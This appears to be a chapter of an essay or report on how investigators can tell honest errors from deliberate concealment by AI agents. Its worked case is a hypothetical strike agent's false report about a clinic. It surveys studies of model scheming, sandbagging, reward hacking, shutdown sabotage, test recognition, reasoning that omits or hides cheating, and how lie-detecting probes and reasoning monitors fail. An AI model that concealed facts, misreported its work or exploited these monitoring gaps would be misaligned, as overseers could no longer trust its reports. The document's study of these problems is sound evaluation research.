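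xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training for honesty reduced deception, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes how the company does it: a language model judges how serious an undesirable behaviour is, and the training reward falls accordingly. Such training can make a model more honest, or it can teach the model which kinds of prompt carry a penalty. Scores also need checking. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on 12 August, and the company corrected its MASK result five days later.

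An independent researcher repeated the benchmark with seven newer models in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. Most fit the earlier pattern, in which more computing power goes with less honesty, or were even less honest than it predicts. Two were much more honest than it predicts and also among the most accurate. This is only a hint that the link between scale and lying depends on how a developer trains the model, because the preview doesn't name the two models or give figures.

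### Covert actions and training against them

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study carried out with Apollo Research, defines a covert action as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". This covers lies, misleading truths and omissions, including silence, and the word "deliberate" makes purpose part of the definition.

The researchers built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. They found covert actions in models from several companies, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and refuse any task it cannot do without breaking the rules. After this training, the rate of covert actions in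 environments that differed from the training ones fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

A separate test used conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, in which a model might claim to have fixed code when it had not. Deception in this test fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because the methods differ, and says it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. The second test may be the better guide for a targeting cell, because a false claim about finished work resembles a false strike report more than most elaborate plots do.

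This study comes closer to showing purpose than MASK does, because the researchers read the models' chains of thought, where a model may write that it has a fact and plans to leave it out. OpenAI says its results depend on being able to read and trust this reasoning text. Without it, a model that withheld a fact and a model that forgot it could look the same. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test because it thinks the testers want a low score, in which case it isn't hiding anything from them.

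The fall to 0.4 per cent also has more than one possible explanation. The training might have removed the tendency to conceal, taught the models to conceal better, or made them more likely to notice that they were in a test. To examine the last possibility, the researchers edited the chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they added them. After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 per cent of cases, up from 2.3 per cent. That increase is too small to explain the whole fall, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

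The edits also provide evidence about purpose. A person who falsifies records only when no auditor is around probably knows what he is doing, and a model that conceals less when it thinks it is being observed looks similar. But a model that believes it is in a test may just do what it thinks the test rewards, so the drop in concealment suggests purpose but doesn't prove it.

The models in this study date from 2025, and the rates don't carry over to their successors. OpenAI reported further improvements in GPT-5. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties, but that is a judgement about the whole model and doesn't give a rate of concealment. By then there were disputed cases outside the laboratory.

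The training also left a gap that matters for honest mistakes. It rewarded the models for raising a problem before they broke a rule, but it included no examples of a model being rewarded for admitting something it had already done wrong. The researchers left these out because showing a model examples of its own misconduct can make further misconduct more likely. But the strike agent at 15:00 has already helped to destroy a clinic and filed a false report, both in good faith, so it needs to have learned how to go back and correct the record.

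## Behavioral tests that separate error from motive

All five versions of the strike report contain the same "no", so rereading the report cannot show whether the agent made a mistake, took a chance, avoided looking or lied. An investigator can turn to witnesses and past behaviour, as with a human officer, but can also repeat the event. If the operator has kept the text the model was working from, an engineer can restore it, change one detail and have the agent fill in the form again, hundreds of times if necessary. In this counterfactual test, changing a detail that helped to produce the "no" should change how often "no" appears.

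In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated why several models had cheated, deceived or reported wrongdoing. They found that behavioral tests were by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warned that it can be hard to know what a change made in such a test has affected.

### Six changes to the same case

An engineer can give the agent the fact or rule it may have lacked, such as that the building is a clinic or that guards do not end a clinic's protection. If the mistake was honest, it should then disappear.

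Removing the effort needed to query the database separates an agent that skipped the query to save effort from one that skipped it because of the likely answer, as SAFE did with safety evidence. To remove the agent's reason to avoid a "yes", the engineer tells it that the mission will continue regardless of the entry.

The engineer can also tell the agent that the commander has already watched footage of the site, so that a false entry could not fool anyone. The message must not reveal what the footage shows, because that would give the agent in version A the fact it was missing. Finally, someone can ask the agent afterwards what it thought the building was.

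| Change | A, stale list | B, armed guard | C, 20 per cent | D, skipped query | E, hidden clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that the building is a clinic | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes", unless it would have gone ahead anyway | "No" |
| Add the rule on guards | "No" | "Yes" | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Make the query free | Little change | Little change | May run it | Still skips it | Little change |
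| Let the mission continue after a "yes" | "No" | "No" | "No", unless the halt was why it kept quiet | Runs the query, then "yes" | "Yes" |
| Commander has seen the site | "No" | "No" | "No" | Unclear | "Yes" |
| Ask what the building was | "A depot" | "A clinic, but a lawful target" | "Probably a depot" | "Probably a clinic" | May admit or deny it |

These are tendencies, because the same agent can answer differently in two identical runs, so the engineer should begin by rerunning the case unchanged. If the agent writes "yes" in 95 of 100 reruns, the original "no" may have been mostly chance.

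If removing a possible motive leaves an agent's answer unchanged, that is weaker evidence than a changed answer, because another motive can be enough to produce the same answer. In one of Singh and colleagues' cases, a model called Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the main client used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed this in 65 per cent of runs. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it noticeably lowered the rate once the researchers had also removed several other reasons to disclose. A strike agent might likewise hide a clinic both to continue the mission and to protect the unit's record. Removing either reason alone could leave its "no" unchanged, so the engineer should also remove both together.

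### False entries at 12, 14 and 48 per cent

Suppose engineers collect records of past strikes on clinics where the site file identified the clinic and the correct entry was "yes". They run the agent on each case under two conditions, one where a "yes" has no consequences and one where it halts the mission. When a "yes" has no consequences, the agent falsely writes "no" in 12 per cent of runs.

If the figure is 14 per cent when a "yes" halts the mission, the agent's mistakes hardly depend on the consequences, and it is probably overlooking a line in the file or misapplying a rule. If the figure is 48 per cent, the file and the legal instructions cannot explain the 36 extra false entries in every hundred, because both are the same in the two conditions.

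Even then, about 12 of the 48 false "no" answers would probably have occurred anyway. Assuming that the threat of a halt never prevents a false "no", the chance that it caused one of the 48 picked at random is about 36 in 48, or 75 per cent. That might persuade a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, but it is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the rate of false "no" answers is 14 per cent, the chance is 2 in 14.

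A jump to 48 per cent also doesn't prove concealment, because an agent that is honestly unsure about a building should want more evidence before writing "yes" when a needless "yes" would have worse consequences. Such an agent belongs with version C. To rule out uncertainty, the engineers can copy the agent just before it fills in the entry and ask the copy a neutral question about the building. If the copy confidently identifies a clinic and the original still writes "no" only when the truth would have bad consequences, uncertainty no longer explains the difference.

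### How many runs, and which controls

For n runs in each condition and false-entry rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the true difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

| Runs per condition | True difference if the rates are 12% and 14% | True difference if the rates are 12% and 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 to 15 points | 19 to 53 points |
| 200 | −5 to 9 points | 28 to 44 points |
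| 1,000 | −1 to 5 points | 32 to 40 points |

Fifty runs are enough to detect a strong motive but not to rule one out, because the real gap between conditions could be 15 percentage points when the measured gap is only 2. To conclude that the motive makes no practical difference, the engineers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 5 points either way, and show that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If the measured gap is 2 points, this takes about 1,000 runs per condition.

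The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but fifty reruns of the same strike are not, because a badly written site file will mislead the agent repeatedly. If each strike has m runs and the results within a strike have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 strikes, 50 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2, a thousand runs carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. Using the same strikes in both conditions recovers some of the lost information, but adding new strikes helps more than repeating old ones.

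The comparison also needs strikes where "no" is correct. If the agent writes "yes" about everything when "yes" has no consequences, it will make fewer false "no" entries without being more honest. Some runs should reverse the question ("Was the strike free of possible violations?"), in case the agent favours the word "no". The sentences that state the consequences of each answer should match in length and tone. Testers should also check that a separate copy of the agent understands those consequences, because an agent that missed the sentence about halting the mission will look innocent only because it didn't know what "yes" would do.

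### Deceptive reports without a deceptive mechanism

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how easily an output can mislead an investigator. A machine tosses one coin to decide whether it declares that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This output looks deceitful, but the two tosses are independent of each other and of what the user believes. Weighting the coins toward this combination would make it more frequent without making the machine any more deceitful.

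Shkolnikov describes four mistakes researchers make when inferring a mechanism from such an output. He tested for each on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights anyone can download, so he could measure how strongly a model favoured each answer before the surrounding program picked one.

He uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. He showed the models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and had them reply only "DONE". At that point, the text and the model's state were identical in every run, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he instead put a choice into the text ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability, so they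 could keep a secret choice when there was one. Similarly, an agent might have come up with its explanation for writing "no" only when someone asked.

Selection misattribution is the mistake of assuming that the model favoured the answer it gave. The program that runs a model usually discards the least likely words, then picks from the rest partly by chance. Shkolnikov asked yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The false answer was still available after the discarding step in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. Some of these false answers were given even though the model favoured the true one. When a random selector chose the answer instead, about 53 per cent of the answers were false.

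A model may also favour a false answer for reasons other than that it misleads. Assuming that it favours the answer because it misleads is utility misattribution. To test for this, Shkolnikov rebuilt the insider-trading experiment and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she didn't know, the preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This is good evidence that the models' answers were influenced by whether the lie could work. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on positively worded questions, and only 8 points and 1 point on negatively worded ones. He also varied whether denial would save or forfeit the profits, but checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood those conditions, so he drew no firm conclusion about profit.

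Finally, emergence misattribution is the error of crediting a model with inventing a deceptive strategy that came from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov gave the models only an aim and a reason to hide the tip in some runs, and exact instructions for hiding it in others. The explicit instructions raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Large gaps remained when the models could reason before answering.

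He makes the same objection to the original insider-trading study. The prompt gave GPT-4 its role, and rewording the prompt greatly affected how often the model made the trade. The researchers also let chance influence each step, which then became part of the text the model continued. On his reading, the study shows that GPT-4 can produce a coherent story about a deceitful trader, but not whether the aim to deceive was GPT-4's own.

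That criticism matters less for the strike report than for debates about whether models have goals of their own. An agent can conceal something without having come up with the aim to mislead, and under Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit, the aim can come from outside. A clerk who lies because his employer rewards good news has still lied. Where the strategy came from matters more for deciding whether the person who wrote the prompt should share the blame.

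The experiments come from a preprint by one independent researcher and cover two models that are much smaller than the leading ones. They show that these mistakes are possible, but not how often other studies have made them.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are lacking. They give three reasons, which apply equally to an investigator examining a single false report.

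The first reason is that deception can be a reflex. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues call both instinct and learned habit conditioned deception. In complex deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs, as a bluffing poker player does. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

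The comparison between 12 and 48 per cent cannot separate concealment from a trained reflex. Suppose that training rewarded the agent for finished missions, and it learned to write "no" wherever the form mentions a halt. Its false entries would rise to 48 per cent even if it never considered the commander. A better test is to tell the agent that the commander has seen the site, because a reflex should continue even when a false entry can no longer deceive the commander. A reflex would still be a serious fault, and retraining might fix either problem, but a reflex would not be concealment as the law understands it.

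Role-play also complicates these tests. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and, as a novelist would, described its own rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real. When they asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it very often said AI researcher, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users.

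A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini maintained this under questioning and gave it up only in response to strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's training. By contrast, a single sentence telling the model to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK role. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen. Similarly, a unit that tells its agent "all sites on this list have been verified" may give it an honest false belief.

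Explaining an action requires identifying both a belief and a desire. Researchers can safely assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does, but they are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. Agents are easier to study than chatbots in one respect, because their actions can contradict their words. For example, an agent that called a site a depot would contradict itself by sending ambulances there.

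### Unclear instructions mistaken for a motive

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Many readers interpreted this as a drive to survive, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models could not tell which of two instructions mattered more.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test for distinguishing error from motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to keep requesting maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. If Gemini requested another problem as instructed, it would never submit its answers. The researchers ran each main condition 1,000 times.

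| Condition | Gemini requested the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Same priority, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

Obedience was defined so strictly that, in the first condition, a run counted as disobedient even if Gemini only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. The fourth condition is the most informative, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when the threat was greater. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also did not try to avoid shutdown under the clear instructions, in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

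Other wordings worked less well. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models still subverted the shutdown to finish a task, and how often they did so depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Google DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setting and confirmed that they were less effective than DeepMind's. Both teams think an urge to finish the task explains the behavior better than a general will to survive.

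One commenter on the study raised a stronger objection, that a clear order might outweigh a motive without removing it. A model could work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but give the order more weight. The research team agreed that a model can reason this way about the task it has been given, but saw no evidence of a broader drive. The control in which the shutdown came after the task supports the team's reply, because it removed the conflict without adding an order.

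Researchers later found the same confusion in apparent sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, models read that scoring above 50 per cent on an arithmetic test would prevent their deployment. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored at or below 50 per cent in 60.5 per cent of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6 per cent. But the instructions also mentioned the aim of finding out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often took this as a request for a low score. Clearer instructions reduced the figures to 4.2 per cent for R1 and zero for o3, although the consequences of a high score stayed the same.

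The strike agent may have had unclear instructions of this kind, such as "complete the report so that operations can continue", which it could take as an order to write "no". The engineers should rerun the case with an added sentence that puts accuracy ahead of the mission, and separately with a form that the agent completes only after the mission ends. If the false entries disappear in both reruns, the wording probably caused them. For a human officer, such a misreading would cast doubt on any intent to deceive, but it would not show that he thought the "no" was true.

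### Asking the agent what it did

Asking the agent takes much less work, and the answers are sometimes informative. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests AI models, describes cheating it found during its evaluations. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

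When asked whether its actions were what the user wanted, o3 reliably said yes on some other tasks where it had cheated. Asking the same question about the strike report could reveal concealment in one case and an honest misunderstanding of the rules in another. Recognising the cheating did little to prevent it. When a prompt presented a task as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR notes that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

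Shkolnikov's point about deferred commitment applies here too. METR put the question after o3 had produced its plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the cheating when asked, but not that it had recognised it beforehand. The engineers get better evidence by questioning a copy of the agent just before it writes the entry.

The framing of a question can also reverse a model's answer. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* points to a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking read the file containing the secret number. When the researchers questioned the model as the player, it called reading the file legitimate 80 per cent of the time. When they presented the same record as someone else's, it never called it legitimate. The researchers call this rationalisation, while the commenter suspects that the model has no fixed view to misreport. Either way, an investigator should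 ask the question both ways and give little weight to the answers if they conflict.

A false answer about an earlier report is also not necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Singh and colleagues traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to its tendency to stay consistent with past behaviour that they had written into its history. If the strike agent files an honest but wrong "no" at 14:10 and repeats it at 18:00, after the footage has arrived, the engineers should rerun the later question with the earlier report removed from the text. If the agent then mentions the clinic, it may have repeated the "no" to stay consistent with its earlier report.

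*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess, on request, any violations of its instructions or policies in its latest response. They rewarded the confession only for its honesty. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, they compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a wrongdoer for turning himself in and lets him keep what he gained. A model that lied in its response therefore has no incentive to lie again in its confession. The training also gives the model practice in admitting what it has already done, which OpenAI's earlier training against covert actions did not.

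*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the method misses few cases of misbehaviour, but notes that the method trains the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. A confession also covers only what the model recognises as a violation, so in version B the agent would sincerely report that it had followed the law.

A confession is stronger evidence of concealment when the agent rarely confesses wrongly. Suppose that 30 per cent of an agent's false "no" entries are concealment and the rest are honest errors. Suppose also that the agent confesses to hiding the truth in 80 per cent of the concealment cases and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of the honest ones. The chance of concealment is then 87 per cent if it confesses and about 8 per cent if it doesn't. If it confessed wrongly in 40 per cent of the honest cases, a confession would mean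 only a 46 per cent chance of concealment. Engineers can measure the rate of wrong confessions by questioning the agent about errors they planted in its data.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves in a rerun as it did originally, but models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and agent work, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in every family from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because the models were asked, these scores do not show how often they consider the question on their own.

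Li and colleagues point out that a model's recognition of a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it infers that it is being watched, or badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Gemini often treated the shutdown message as possibly part of a puzzle. It did this in 89 per cent of the runs where it had been told to allow a shutdown and did not comply at once.

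The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adjusting the activations associated with recognising a test. It also cites work on models with public weights in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect. Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that also works out what the testers want to measure, since only the second can tailor its behaviour to the test. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance about equally often whether or not it said it might be in a test, although it may have suspected a test in other runs without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition the blind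 spot of any behavioural instrument, and cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

If the strike agent can recognise tests, the main risk is that engineers will wrongly conclude it made honest errors. Suppose that in real use it falsely writes "no" in 48 per cent of cases where a "yes" would halt the mission, but in only 12 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the reruns, the engineers will measure a rate of 30 per cent. If it recognises 94 per cent, they will measure about 14 per cent, the result that seemed to point to honest error.

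Replaying the agent's own log, with its real file names and clutter, should make a rerun harder to recognise as a test than an invented scenario. The sentence the engineers add can still give the test away, because few real commanders tell an agent that its answer will not affect the mission. The agent may therefore recognise the test more often in the baseline condition. The engineers can check this by showing both versions to separate copies of the agent and asking which one looks like a test.

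## Evidence from inside the model: reasoning text and activations

An agent may notice a behavioural test and act differently, and rerunning the test does not solve this problem. An operator who kept the right records can also examine the original event. The chain of thought shows what the agent wrote before it filled in the entry, and running the same model on the saved text reproduces almost exactly the activations that produced the entry.

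Human defendants leave no records like a model's reasoning text and activations. A former US federal judge who reviewed the textbook *Law and Neuroscience* (*Book Review*, 2015) used to tell jurors that nobody can read another person's mind. Neuroscientists have since tested whether a brain scan could help do so.

### Knowledge and recklessness in a brain scanner

Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, studied knowledge and recklessness, the two mental states in the *Model Penal Code* that lay people find hardest to tell apart. Forty adults decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint while a scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in blood flow. Each trial showed between one and five suitcases, only one of which contained contraband, and anyone who agreed would carry one picked at random.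 Participants knew they would be carrying contraband when there was only one suitcase, but when there were five the risk was 20 per cent, the same as the agent's estimate in version C. The screen also showed the chance of a search, from 0 to 80 per cent.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to infer from a scan alone whether the participant was in the knowing or the reckless situation. They used only trials in which people agreed to carry the suitcase. The table gives the results for the 20 participants who saw the chance of a search before the suitcases. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random pair of scans, one from each situation, in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

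| Reckless situation compared with certainty | Correct classifications | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk (five suitcases) | 71% | 0.79 |
| 25% risk (four suitcases) | 76% | 0.82 |
| 33% risk (three suitcases) | 80% | 0.92 |
| 50% risk (two suitcases) | 55% | 0.68 |

The result for a 50 per cent risk was not significantly better than guessing. The agent in version D thought a clinic very likely, which is closer to certainty than 50 per cent, so a scan of a human in its position would probably help even less.

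The method failed for the other 20 participants, who saw the suitcases before they saw the chance of a search. The model classified only 32 per cent of their scans correctly, even though they looked at the same pictures. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may wait for all the information before they work out the risks. The scans did not reveal a fixed state of knowledge that appears as soon as someone learns a fact.

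The researchers warn against using the method in court. Their participants all came from one part of Virginia, were in the scanner when they decided, faced no risk of prison, and knew the exact probabilities. The same brain activity might appear in situations that have nothing to do with knowledge or recklessness. To train the model, the researchers already had to know which state each participant was in, and they inferred this by common sense from the number of suitcases. They add that a verdict's legitimacy depends on jurors judging the defendant for themselves.

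American judges have been cautious about brain scans as lie detectors too. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes three US cases in which a party offered such evidence, and none of the courts admitted it. Courts consider, among other things, whether other scientists can test the method, how often it errs, and whether the scientific community generally accepts it. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* gives a more fundamental reason for caution, which is that the law judges actions and mental states. Evidence about behaviour is easy to put in those terms, whereas brain data usually need interpretation first.

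Some of these obstacles don't apply to an AI agent. Engineers can recover its activations from the moment of the act and repeat the measurement thousands of times. But they still need some other way to know which of their training examples are lies.

### What the reasoning text can show

The chain of thought is much easier to interpret than activations because it is in ordinary language. In version C, it might contain the agent's doubt. In version B, it might contain the rule the agent applied, such as "an armed guard ends a clinic's protection". This would be good evidence of an honest legal error, because the wrong rule would appear before anyone had asked the agent to justify itself. In versions D and E, the agent might give a reason in the text, for example that confirming the clinic would halt the mission.

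None of this is a confession. A person who confesses tells someone else what he did, and the police can question him about it. A model writes its chain of thought while working out an answer, and training shapes that text largely by rewarding the answers it leads to, not by rewarding an accurate account of what produced them. The text may therefore include sentences that had no effect on the entry and omit things that did.

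Engineers can test whether a sentence in the agent's reasoning affected its answer by removing the sentence and letting the agent continue, much as OpenAI did with remarks about being tested. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may have had no effect, but the consideration it expressed may also have influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's reasoning text leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek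 R1 in about 39 per cent. They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose the hinted answer almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

An agent could therefore respond to the line in its instructions about halting the mission without ever writing about it. A chain of thought that looks innocent is weak evidence that the agent is innocent, and training can make it weaker. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. A unit that retrained its agent whenever the reasoning looked bad might make the reasoning look better without stopping the false reports.

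One reply is that a model needs written reasoning for difficult work, so it cannot easily leave a complicated plan out of that reasoning. This is plausible for the variant in which the agent misleads its commander over several hours, but writing "no" on a form takes no planning.

These results come from 2025 models, and newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

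Even so, a reader of a model's reasoning can catch many of its lies when the model has no incentive to keep them out. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instructed a range of models to lie about trivia they knew. A second model, GPT-5.5 Pro, then read each conversation and the reasoning, but not the instruction to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, was 0.95 or more on most of the stronger models, where guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out reasoning before it answers, it scored 0.53, so nearly all of its success came from the reasoning rather than the answers. The researchers had not told the models to keep anything out of their reasoning, but an agent that really wanted to deceive might do so.

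### How a probe works

A probe is meant to work even when the model writes nothing incriminating. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through dozens of successive stages of calculation called layers. At each layer, a token has a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. To build a probe for lying, engineers collect honest and dishonest answers from the model and save the activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds a constant b:

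score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights until the lies tend to score high and the honest answers low. The engineers then choose a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie, and test the probe on answers they kept out of training.

The arithmetic behind a probe is simple, but choosing the examples is harder because training will use any difference between the honest and dishonest answers. If every dishonest answer followed an instruction to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

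Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential deception probe in 2025. Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt it, explain that its training examples combine an instruction to be honest or deceptive with the opening words of a factual statement. The probe rates a new answer by averaging its scores over all the tokens. The Apollo team set the threshold so that the probe would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless answers, and reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies in a role-playing test.

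The rebuilt version matched this figure only when Cooney and colleagues copied an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole answer by its average token score. With only the threshold corrected, the same probe caught 73.2 per cent.

Two features of the strike report could make such a probe less reliable. The entry is only one word long, so the probe would average over far less text than it would for a paragraph. That word is also "no", and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites research in which linear probes often failed when statements changed from affirmative to negative, because the probes did not distinguish lying from negation.

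Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the model. They had six models argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. On models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the probes did no better than guessing. On models with 7 billion or more, the probes were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and above 90 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Accuracy was highest about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

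Boxo and colleagues also looked for a single internal "lie signal" and did not find one. They trained a probe, removed the pattern it used from the activations, and trained another, repeating this until no useful pattern remained. They found about 20 such patterns in a small model and nearly 100 in the larger ones, which they interpret as many representations of deception. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that this procedure cannot distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that happens to accompany it. Arguments for wrong answers may also be vaguer or more strained, and some of the patterns could reflect that. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that they explicitly prompted the models to produce the arguments, and that models arguably lack the consistency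 that intention requires.

### Different lies, different results

*Liars' Bench* (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work on lies unlike those used to train them, using models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the simplest setting, in which the model is told to deceive and its reply counts as a lie if it gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. In another setting, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows. In a third, the model says the opposite of what it normally says about itself.

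Cooney and colleagues report that detectors scored close to chance in many of these settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports that they did worst where nobody could infer the lie from the conversation alone. At least in version E, the strike report is easier in that respect because the site file in the agent's log identifies the clinic.

Some of the detectors' apparent failures may be due to errors in the benchmark, since a wrong answer key can cause a correct answer to be labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels for one setting, in which Llama seemed to give wrong answers on purpose to avoid helping with harm. The checker disagreed with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies, compared with 13 per cent on honest answers.

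A more basic difficulty is that training a model to lie may instead give it a reflex or a sincere false belief, as Smith and colleagues suggested. A lie detector would then be right not to flag its answers. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. One kind acted on the belief that the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief, then tested whether the models used the belief in new tasks. The newer of two base models did so in 78 per cent of cases.

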